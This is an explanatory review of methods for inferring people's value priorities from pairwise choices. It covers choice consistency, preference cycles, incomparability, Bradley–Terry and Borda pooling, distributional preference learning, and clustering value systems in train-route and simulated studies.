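These figures make people look steadier than they are. Someone who picks their usual patient 86% of the time will, if asked the same question twice, give different answers 24% of the time. The measure also takes the usual choice to be whichever one the person made more often, so someone who flipped a coin for each of 20 answers would score 59% on average, not 50%.

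The best predictor of whether a person's answer changed was how close the two patients were for that person. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, and stability on the three divisive comparisons rose with the difference between the patients' totals (a correlation of 0.43). The fit included the repeated comparisons, however, so wavering on one of them would itself have brought its two totals closer. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. Slower answers were no more stable, and on the divisive comparisons, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer on average. Slips of the finger don't explain the changes either, because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

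A larger study avoided this problem by estimating difficulty from the other comparisons, and found the same link. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Each patient was described by eight features. People went against their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People who considered more features or took longer to answer gave less stable answers.

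The link between wavering and difficulty supports the choice models, which predict that people waver most when two scores are close. Independent errors are easy to correct by repeating the question. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority of three answers will match it 95% of the time. Wavering is a bigger problem when the answers follow a trend, because the person's ordering may then be changing.

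### Telling a change of mind from noise

Suppose someone puts safety above comfort in 9 of 10 answers one week and in 1 of 10 the next. Safety has won half the comparisons, so the model gives the two values equal scores. However, two answers from the same week agree 82% of the time, while two from different weeks agree only 18% of the time. If the person had been choosing at random, both figures would be 50%. An analyst can therefore tell a shift between weeks from random choice by repeating some questions within a session and others across sessions, then comparing how often the answers agree.

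Another approach is to fit a separate model to each session and check whether the models make the same predictions. Boerstler and colleagues did this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The table shows how often two models predicted the same choice, averaged over all possible pairs of patients.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
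| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule without errors, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The last row comes from simulated answers that always followed one rule. It is below 100% because 60 answers are too few to recover the rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between the first and last rows as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person with fixed weights who made ordinary errors would also score below the last row, so a fairer baseline would include errors at a realistic rate. The small gap between the first two rows is also less striking than it looks, because the models of the same person used only one session each and so were less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions.

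The larger study has better evidence of real change because it looked for trends. Agreement between a person's session models fell as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Errors at a constant rate would not cause this decline. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than the median, the team also trained a model on one session and used it to predict later answers. Its predictions got significantly worse with time for three of the four training sessions. Growing fatigue could have the same effect by adding errors to the later sessions. Using the last session to predict earlier ones would help to separate the two explanations. If people's priorities drift, a model trained on the last session should predict the session just before it better than the first session, whereas fatigue should make the first session easier to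 predict.

In this unstable group, the measured shift in the importance of the features rose with the number of sessions (a correlation of 0.74), but this is weaker evidence of changing priorities than it looks. The measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only grow. Noisy answers would also make the fitted weights change between sessions, even if the person's priorities were fixed.

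Unstable answers make a person harder to predict, whatever the cause. When the team fitted a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model to each person, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures.

Even when a change is proven, the analyst must still decide which answers to use. The most stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons.

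Interviews can supply those reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 4 of 20 people changed an opinion during the conversation. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Weighting recent answers more heavily makes sense for people who change their minds for a reason, while averaging makes sense for someone whose answers vary without one. If the analyst can't tell which applies, the simplest remedy is to show the person both answers and ask which one they stand by.

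### Cycles

Suppose someone compares safety, comfort and cost, ten times per pair. They choose safety over comfort in 8 of the 10 comparisons, comfort over cost in 8, and cost over safety in 8. Each value wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for every pair. Someone who answered 50/50 on every pair would get the same scores, so an analyst who looks only at the scores will report that this person is indifferent, although their answers were fairly firm.

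A goodness-of-fit test distinguishes these two people. It gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the cycle, so 30 answers are enough to reject the Bradley–Terry model. But they don't show that the person lacks an ordering, because cycles can have several causes.

One cause of cycles is error. The person in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90, would produce a cycle 11% of the time when answering each question once. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer doesn't always help. If someone finds three values equally important and chooses at random between each pair, the majority answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time, for any odd number of answers per pair.

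Cycles can also arise when a person always has an ordering but the ordering changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober illustrate this in *Transitivity of Preferences* with an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days of the week and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. Each day she ranks the places by distance, but over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

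There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any ordering of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person always answers from some ordering, the probabilities of these three answers can therefore add up to at most 2. Researchers usually write this as the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The academic is exactly at the limit. The cycle of safety, comfort and cost exceeds it, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. But those proportions come from only ten answers per pair, and a person at the limit would produce a cycle at least that strong about one time in twelve. With twenty answers per pair in the same proportions, the chance falls to about one in sixty.

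Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 existing data sets, each pooling answers from many people. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, which is no more than chance would produce. They conclude that the evidence for cyclical preferences is much weaker than psychologists had believed. But pooled data are poorly suited to detecting cycles, because if a few people had real cycles, everyone else's answers would hide them.

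In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to reach the opposite conclusion. People tend to answer quickly when they have a clear preference, so errors should be slow. The researchers infer that someone prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, that person chose x within the limit at least as often as y. If all the preferences in a cycle pass this test, and at least one of them is strict, error can't explain the cycle.

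The data come from people choosing between lotteries. One participant chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of choices, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of choices. But they also chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one 60% of the time. All three preferences passed the test. Another participant's cycle, with proportions of 55%, 80% and 60%, did not pass. The triangle inequality, which requires the three proportions to add up to no more than 2, also separates the two participants. The first participant's proportions add up to 2.15, which violates it, and the second's add up to 1.95, which satisfies it.

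In a rough count, 54% of the majority cycles in one experiment and 90% in another consisted entirely of fast decisions. Typically, people accepted a series of small trades and then reversed them all in one large trade. The same could happen with values. A driver might repeatedly give up a little time for a little less fuel, but then refuse the combined trade. The method assumes that a clear preference leads to a fast answer. This is less certain when people read two profiles with eight features each, because reading may take up most of the response time.

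Models that allow cycles replace the score difference s_i − s_j with a separate number v(i, j) for each pair, where v(j, i) = −v(i, j). In the example, v is 1.39 for each step around the cycle. Such a model can fit any set of proportions, so fitting it explains nothing by itself. A more useful approach is to split each number into two parts:

v(i, j) = s_i − s_j + c(i, j).

With n items and every pair compared, s_i is the sum of v(i, j) over the other items, divided by n. The remainder, c, is the cyclical part. For safety, comfort and cost, all the scores are zero and c is 1.39, so the answers contain a cycle and no ranking. In the earlier example where A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 70% and A beat C only 60%, the scores are 0.60, −0.18 and −0.42, and c is 0.61. Those answers contain a ranking, but the cyclical part is larger than the gap between B and C. If c were reported alongside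 the scores, readers could see that the order of B and C is unreliable.

### Equal, unknown or incomparable

Someone who can't choose between two things may find them exactly equal, may not know which is better, or may believe that neither is better and that they aren't equal either. Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to show that this last case is possible. Suppose a person is choosing between a secure job and one with more freedom, and judges that neither is better. If the jobs were equal, raising the secure job's salary by $100 a year would make it better. Many people would still have no preference, so the jobs can't have been equal.

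Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability, which he takes to mean that the options can't be compared. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), agrees that such options are not equal but argues that they are still comparable. She describes them as "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. On either view, someone trying to learn an ordering can't represent these options on a scale of scores, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher than the other.

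One objection is that one job may be better without the person knowing which, so a raise of $100 would leave them just as undecided. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is unlikely, such as whether coffee or tea tastes better to you. You may find neither better, and still find neither better when the tea is made slightly more fragrant. The reply works well for tastes but less well for jobs, since nobody knows in advance how a job will turn out.

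A forced choice hides these differences. A person who is indifferent can pick either option at random. A person who doesn't know will probably guess, and may guess differently next time. If a person who finds the options incomparable always chooses by the same habit, the result looks like a firm preference. Regenwetter and colleagues make a related criticism of experiments on cycles, which usually don't let people express indifference or a lack of preference.

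The small-improvement argument also suggests an experiment. The table shows how often two people might choose the first option in each pair.

| Pair | Indifferent person | Person who finds the jobs incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| Secure job or free job | 50% | 50% |
| Secure job with raise or without | 95% | 95% |
| Secure job with raise or free job | 95% | 50% |

The first column fits the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2.9 between the secure job with the raise and each of the other two options. The second column does not fit, because no set of scores can put the secure job with the raise far above the original job while leaving both level with the free job. If the analyst asks only the first and third questions, the second person will appear to care little about money. The experiment can't distinguish incomparability from ignorance, because a person who doesn't know which job is better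 could give the same answers.

More information may help someone who does not know enough to choose, but not someone who finds the options incomparable. In the interviews about kidney patients, four people said they needed to know more before they could make a firm judgement. A survey could therefore offer "equally good", "I would need to know more" and "I can't compare these" as separate answers. The formulas for ties would suit only "equally good", because they treat a tie as a sign that two scores are close.

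Indifference can also make a consistent person look unstable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving of a kidney may choose a different one each time without changing their view.

### How people decide between two cases

The interview study asked 20 members of the public to explain their choices between kidney patients. Most said they did something close to giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, though none described precise weights. Their explanations of particular choices often differed from this method. Ten people used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. Three, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others based their choice on a single feature, or gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour.

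The importance of a feature could also depend on the other features. One person gave more weight to time on the waiting list in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other ways. Two people thought dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. Such answers violate the assumption that everything else stays the same between questions, even though the person may be applying a consistent view.

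The premise is particularly doubtful for named values. Someone may think of cars when asked to choose between safety and comfort, think of flights when the choice is between comfort and cost, and think of medicines when it is between cost and safety. Their answers could form a cycle even if they have a clear ordering in each setting. Missing details have a similar effect. Keswani and colleagues note that people may fill them in differently each time and so change their answers.

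The interviews also support the earlier point that features of patients are not values. Some people counted time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and some as a matter of fairness.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed a choice model to represent such rules. It first transforms each feature and then adds up the results:

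P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h_1(x_1) − h_1(y_1) + … + h_m(x_m) − h_m(y_m)))).

Here x_k is patient x's value on feature k, and the model learns each function h_k from the person's choices. The weighted sum is the special case where every h_k multiplies the feature by a fixed weight. A step function can represent a threshold, and a curve that flattens can represent diminishing returns. In a more flexible version, the function for one feature can depend on the value of another.

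Suppose a person cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, and having any adds 2 to the patient's score. They will choose a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with none 88% of the time, but will be evenly split between patients with one and two. A weighted sum would give each dependent a weight of about 1 and predict 73% in both cases. The total effect of going from none to two would still be right, so the rank of this feature among the others might not change, but the exchange rates would be wrong.

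Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 55 people from the studies by Boerstler and colleagues, and on five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's answers and used it to predict the rest.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Plain weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
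| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, transforming the features hardly improved the predictions. This may be because each feature in the first study had only three levels, too few to show much of a curve, and because people contradict some of their own answers, so no model can predict all of them. The transformation did improve predictions for simulated people, which shows that the model can learn thresholds when they exist, but the team designed those people to use thresholds.

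The main reason to prefer the new model is therefore what it shows about how a person decides. For one real participant, it was right 78% of the time, against 76% for the weighted sum. According to the model, the first dependent mattered much more to this participant than the second, and years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependents. Asking the participant whether this description is correct would be a better test of the model than a difference of two percentage points in accuracy. Cousins and colleagues have not yet done this and say that the model needs user studies.

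Some of the rules from the interviews still cannot be captured. One person put years of life gained first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". "Close" could mean, for example, a difference of less than five years.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X and Y are close on years, so the person decides on dependents and chooses X over Y. The person chooses Y over Z for the same reason. But Z gains eight more years than X, so the person chooses Z over X. The person can apply this rule without error and produce a cycle every time. Neither the plain weighted sum nor the model with transformed features can represent this rule, because both give each patient a total score, and total scores always form an ordering. To detect such a rule, the analyst has to include sets of three options whose small differences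 add up to a large one.

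## When the answers come from many people

Most surveys collect a few answers from each of many people, and analysts often fit one set of scores to all the answers. If people order the values differently, their pooled answers contradict one another just as one wavering person's answers do, even when each person's own ordering is clear and stable. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), on ranking AI models from users' comparisons, criticises the usual single Bradley–Terry fit for treating differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

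### A ranking that most people reject

Suppose 60% of people rank three values in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and people compare every pair equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of those with A and all of those with C, or 70% overall. C wins 20%. The Bradley–Terry model fits scores of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so it ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B.

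| Pair | People who prefer the first value | Prediction of the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

An analyst who compares the last two columns will see that the model fits poorly, but a good fit would not rule out disagreement between people. If each person's scores differ from the average by independent Gumbel-distributed amounts, the pooled answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, even if no individual ever changes their answer to a question.

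### What the pooled scores measure

The Borda count of an item is the average probability that a respondent prefers it to another item on the list. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry fit always orders items by their Borda counts when the answers depend on what they call hidden context. This is anything that influences the answers but is missing from the model, such as the respondent's identity, the criterion they have in mind or, for a single respondent, the week.

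The theorem follows because, as described earlier, the fit makes each item's expected wins equal its observed wins. Expected wins rise with the score, so an item with more wins must have a higher score. Ridge regularisation, which the theorem includes, doesn't change this order. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn with equal probability and a separate score for each item. It doesn't cover a weighted sum of promotion scores, which may be unable to reproduce every item's wins.

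The assumption about pairs matters in practice. In the example, A and B tie if the survey compares them exactly twice as often as it compares each of the other pairs, and A comes first if it compares them more often than that. Active querying could easily exceed that threshold, because everyone agrees about B and C, while the contest between A and B is close.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, studied what happens when some pairs are compared much more often than others. They trained a language model to predict which of 12 events would follow when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. A simulated judge compared two candidate events and picked the one closer to what had really happened, so the real event was the hidden context. The pairs were uneven because most of the candidates came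 from the language model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 situations, the order of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores differed from the Borda order.

Shi and colleagues also calculated the sizes of the scores, which the earlier theorem does not determine. When converted into probabilities, the best-fitting scores gave an average of 37.9% to events that never occurred in the given situation. An event that never happens can still win comparisons by being closer to the truth than its rival. Pooled scores for values have the same problem. Under Luce's rule, the scores in the example predict that 38% of people would name A as the most important value, 51% B and 11% C, but the actual shares would be 60%, 40% and 0%.

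### How strongly people feel

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled scores rank items by how much they matter to people on average if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item. When this condition doesn't hold, the ranking can fail. In their counterexample, a chatbot advises on college admissions and learns from students' comparisons of its answers. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, has a value of 10 for the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 for the others, who have to read past it. The average value is 1.2, but 80% of students prefer an answer without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

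Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages when each comparison comes from an unidentified person who makes no errors, because such answers don't show how strong each preference is.

Asking the same person repeatedly can help if people make errors. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* examines this for a single user whose preferences vary between tasks, and the arithmetic is the same for many people. Suppose A is ahead of B by 2 for 60% of people, and B is ahead of A by 4 for the other 40%. The average gap favours B by 0.4, but A wins 54% of comparisons. One answer from each of a million people would reveal only the 54%. Repeated answers would show that the first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second only 2% of the time, from which the analyst could calculate the gaps. This works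 only if everyone has the same choice consistency.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to detect the disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, fits an average μ and a spread σ for each item instead of a single score:

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law with uncorrelated errors, but σ now includes differences between people as well as errors within them. The method also calculates how much of the total variation comes from differences between the items' averages.

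The team tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. Differences between the averages accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the team combined the two and hid which was which. When a prompt was designed to trick the chatbot, an ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data alone. A large spread is therefore a sign that a single score leaves something out, but it doesn't show who disagrees, or whether the cause is disagreement or error.

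### For and against Borda as a social ranking

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss functions used in training as implicit voting rules. An analyst who fits one Bradley–Terry model to a whole society has in effect chosen Borda, which raises the question of whether Borda is a good choice.

In the example, it is reasonable to put B first. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. Choosing B instead of A gives the 60% their second choice rather than their first, but gives the 40% their first choice rather than their last. Borda also limits the influence of people with extreme views, because the most a person can do for an item is rank it above everything else on the list. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be good or bad. It gives no extra weight to students who badly need a grant, but it also prevents a few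 fanatics from outweighing everyone else. Borda always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, whereas majority preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent.

One objection to choosing B is that most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner, and many think a fair rule should choose it. Borda's argument for B also treats every step in a person's ranking as equally large, although nothing in the answers supports that. The 60% may strongly prefer A to B, while the 40% only slightly prefer B to A.

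A more practical objection is that the result depends on which values the survey lists. If the survey leaves out C, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. With C included, B comes first only because everyone ranks it above C, and adding more values that everyone ranks just below B would increase its lead. The analyst who draws up the list can therefore influence the outcome.

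People can also gain under Borda by misreporting their rankings. If the 60% claim to rank C above B, the win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, and A comes first. The 40% can retaliate by claiming to rank C first. C's win rate then rises to 0.7 and it beats A, although everyone prefers B to C. Respondents have little reason to misreport in an academic survey, but they may have one in a public consultation that decides how money is spent.

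Borda is therefore defensible for finding a compromise within a fixed list, but not for finding out what most people put first. In either case, the analyst can publish the majority preference for each pair next to the scores, which would show the conflict between A and B without any extra data.

Another way to get a single result is to learn each person's weights and average them. Researchers have proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer (2023) summarises an analysis of this method he did with Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton. They found that a minority gets its way less often than its size would suggest. For example, suppose 70% of drivers care only about efficiency and 30% only about sustainability, so the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the two groups disagree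 about a pair of routes, the averaged weights favour the minority's choice only if the difference in sustainability is more than 7/3 of the difference in efficiency. If the two differences are independent and follow the same normal distribution, this happens in 26% of such cases, which is less than the minority's 30% share of drivers. When the two groups want almost opposite things, the minority can get its way in almost none of their disagreements.

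Averaging is also open to manipulation. If the majority is large enough and the groups' weights are similar enough, the majority can exaggerate until the average equals its own true weights. Using the weights of one randomly chosen respondent would remove the incentive to exaggerate and give minorities their proportional share, but Feffer notes that people may not want a stranger to decide for them.

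Any pooled result also depends on who answers. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) reports that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of Paris's population, took part in the city's 2023 participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Some studies suggest that participants in such votes tend to be wealthier. In the three-value example, A overtakes B once more than two thirds of respondents belong to the larger group. If that group makes up 70% of the population but only 60% of the respondents, the survey will put B above A, which is wrong even by Borda's own standard.

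### Learning several value systems at once

Instead of forcing everyone into one ranking, an analyst can look for groups of people with similar value systems. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this approach in their 2025 paper on train routes, citing social scientists who see a society as a collection of groups with different value systems. The analyst starts with a guess at each group's weights and then repeats two steps:

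1. Assign each person to the group whose value system matches the largest share of that person's answers.
2. Refit each group's weights to the answers of its members.

In the three-value example, suppose the analyst guesses the order A, C, B for one group and C, B, A for the other. The 60% agree with the first guess on two of the three pairs, the 40% agree with the second guess on two, and neither agrees with the other guess on any. Everyone therefore joins the right group, and refitting recovers both orders exactly.

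A bad starting guess can ruin the result. If the analyst starts with the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B, everyone joins the first group, the second stays empty, and the method returns one pooled ranking. To reduce this risk, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep several candidate groupings. They randomly add or remove groups or move people between groups, then refit and keep the better results.

The method needs a record of who gave each answer, and it needs several answers from each person, because someone who has only compared B with C could belong to either group. The method also does not determine how to handle the disagreement. A navigation program can recommend a different route to each group, but a municipality that must choose one subsidy scheme still has to decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

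Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding and the weights together, and they give an example of why this matters. A person ranks three options in the order e1, e2, e3. On the first value alone the order is e1, e3, e2, and on the second it is e2, e3, e1. With promotion scores of (1, 0) for e1, (0, 1) for e2 and (0.3, 0.3) for e3, weights of (0.6, 0.4) reproduce the person's ranking. If e3 instead scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights do, because preferring e1 to e2 requires a larger weight on the first value and preferring e2 to e3 requires a larger weight on the second. Both sets of scores fit the orderings on each value, so an analyst who settles the grounding first may choose the set that makes the person look irrational.

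### The Swiss train study

The team applied the method to a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The team assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. When one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter headway, which happened in 28% of cases, they let the program rank either one as more comfortable.

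With one value system for everybody, the program matched 80.7% of people's choices on average and gave comfort a weight of 0.99. That weight is implausible because it implies that Swiss travellers care almost nothing about time or money. The team suggests that the program exploited the open cases. The network that scored comfort also received each route's time and cost, so in those cases it could give a route a high comfort score simply because people tended to choose it. The weights are also unreliable because the comparisons on single values recorded only which route won, and this doesn't determine the relative scales of the three scores.

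When the team learned the grounding first and the weights afterwards, the match fell to 75.0%. When it relaxed the requirement that the scores fit the definitions of the values, the match rose to 89.5%, with weights of 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. But the learned time scores then agreed with the actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons. A network that did not use the values reached a match of 96.4%. Evidently, either a weighted sum of the three values missed some of what people wanted, or the network was flexible enough to fit noise in the data.

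With three groups, the overall match rose to 84.5%. The table gives averages over ten runs of the program.

| Group | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | People | Choices matched | Travelling on business | Travelling to shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | (0.02, 0.05, 0.92) | 262 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | (0.70, 0.04, 0.26) | 88 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | (0.05, 0.89, 0.06) | 38 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
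| Everyone | | 388 | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% is small, about one more matched choice for every three people. Some improvement was inevitable, because the program chooses the best of three value systems for each person after seeing their answers. Someone who flipped a coin for all nine choices would match any single value system on 50% of them on average, and the closer of two opposite ones on 64%. The percentages appear to be based on the same choices the program learned from, so they don't measure how well the groups would predict new ones.

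The travel purposes are better evidence that the groups are real, because the program was not given them. The time group contained about 20 business travellers, compared with the eight expected from its size alone. The result for shoppers is weaker. They made up 16% of the cost group, twice their overall share, but that is only about six people. Members of the cost group also had lower incomes on average and were less likely to have a car available.

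However, these differences may reflect the kind of trip rather than the kind of person. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has little reason to look at the price, but might belong to the cost group on a Saturday shopping trip. Asking each person about several kinds of trip would help distinguish the two explanations. The team lists value systems that adapt to context as future work.

### How many groups?

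More groups always allow a closer fit, up to the point where each of the 388 people has a group of their own. The analyst then has an accurate description of every individual but no summary of the society. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues balance two measures. Representativeness is the average share of each person's choices that their group's value system matches. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low when two groups are nearly duplicates. The team divides conciseness by the share of choices that the model fails to match:

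score = conciseness / (1 − representativeness).

For three groups, the score is 0.429 / 0.155, or about 2.8. Two groups scored higher but matched only 81.5% of choices, barely more than a single group did. The team therefore judged three groups to be best, despite their lower score. The program itself did not limit the number of groups, since it used as many as it was allowed, up to 12.

When fitting the groups, the program also rewards disagreement between them. This discourages duplicates but may push the weights towards extremes. Each of the three groups in the table looks devoted to a single value, and at least part of that may come from the reward rather than the travellers.

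A more direct test would be to form the groups from seven of each person's choices and use them to predict the other two. Extra groups that only fit chance patterns in the choices would not improve those predictions, so the analyst could stop adding groups when the predictions stopped improving.

### Societies that compare trajectories

In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to trajectories. The program first forms groups from a fixed set of comparisons, as in the train study. It then alternates between training a policy and collecting new comparisons, as Christiano's procedure does. Unlike his, this policy can act on any set of weights. Some members of the society compare pairs of trajectories overall and on each value, and the program uses their answers to update the grounding, the weights and the groups. The result is a set of groups, each with its own weights and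 a policy that acts on them.

The team tested the method on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five different value systems, based on professionalism and proximity. The other had 28 drivers with 14 value systems, based on achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). The table compares the new method with two others by the average share of each member's preferences that they predicted correctly on comparisons kept out of training. The 2025 method learns only from the fixed set of comparisons. PbMORL, an existing method, also collects new answers during training but does not form groups, so the team gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each member to the closest set.

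| Society | New method | PbMORL | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 firefighters | 0.968 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| 28 drivers | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.771 |

The new method's large lead over the 2025 method among drivers shows that asking questions during training can help, but the new method also had far more answers to learn from. PbMORL is a fairer comparison. Among drivers, the new method's lead over PbMORL is 0.018, only slightly more than the typical variation between runs (0.013). Its advantage is clearer in the grounding. The new method's scores agreed with 88% of the drivers' comparisons for safety and 75% for comfort, while PbMORL's agreed with 75% and 65%.

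The method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five value systems, but only four to six groups of drivers, who had 14 value systems. The team suspects that different weights often lead to nearly the same preferences, in which case merging those value systems loses little accuracy. The number of groups is therefore not a reliable count of the value systems in a society.

The main obstacle to using the method with real people is the number of questions. According to the settings in the paper's supplement, in each of 400 rounds the program asked 11 of the 15 firefighters about 300 pairs each. Each firefighter therefore judged an average of 88,000 pairs, with three questions about each pair. At ten seconds a pair, a person would need more than 240 hours. The team says that real applications will need far fewer questions.

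### When people mean different things by a value

Both methods learn one grounding for the whole society and let only the weights differ between groups. Abia and colleagues give an example where this fails. Two people consider security the most important value, but one thinks widespread gun ownership provides it and the other thinks strict gun control does. If an analyst merges their value systems, security will still come first, but its merged meaning may match neither person's.

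The same disagreement can hide the role of security in people's choices. Suppose half the respondents think a gun control law promotes security by 1 and the other half think it reduces security by 1. A shared grounding that averages their views gives the law a score of zero, so security seems to play no part in anyone's choice about the law, even though everyone chose based on security. If 80% hold one view, the grounding will probably match that view, and the other 20% will keep choosing the option it rates as less secure. Because the method doesn't allow negative weights, it will tend to give these people a weight near zero on the value they care about most.

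Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can in principle measure disagreement about what a value means by checking how many of each person's comparisons on that value agree with the shared grounding. In the train study, the agreement was perfect because the team generated those comparisons from its own definitions of the three values. The travellers never said which route they found more comfortable. The simulated firefighters and drivers also shared one grounding by design. Neither study therefore tests whether real people agree on what the values mean.

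Abia and colleagues recommend merging personal meanings only when they differ slightly. For opposite meanings, an analyst could split security into two values, such as security through gun ownership and security through gun control, and learn a weight for each. The analyst could also learn a separate grounding for each group, but then the two groups' weights on security would refer to different things, so comparing them would not show which group cares about it more.
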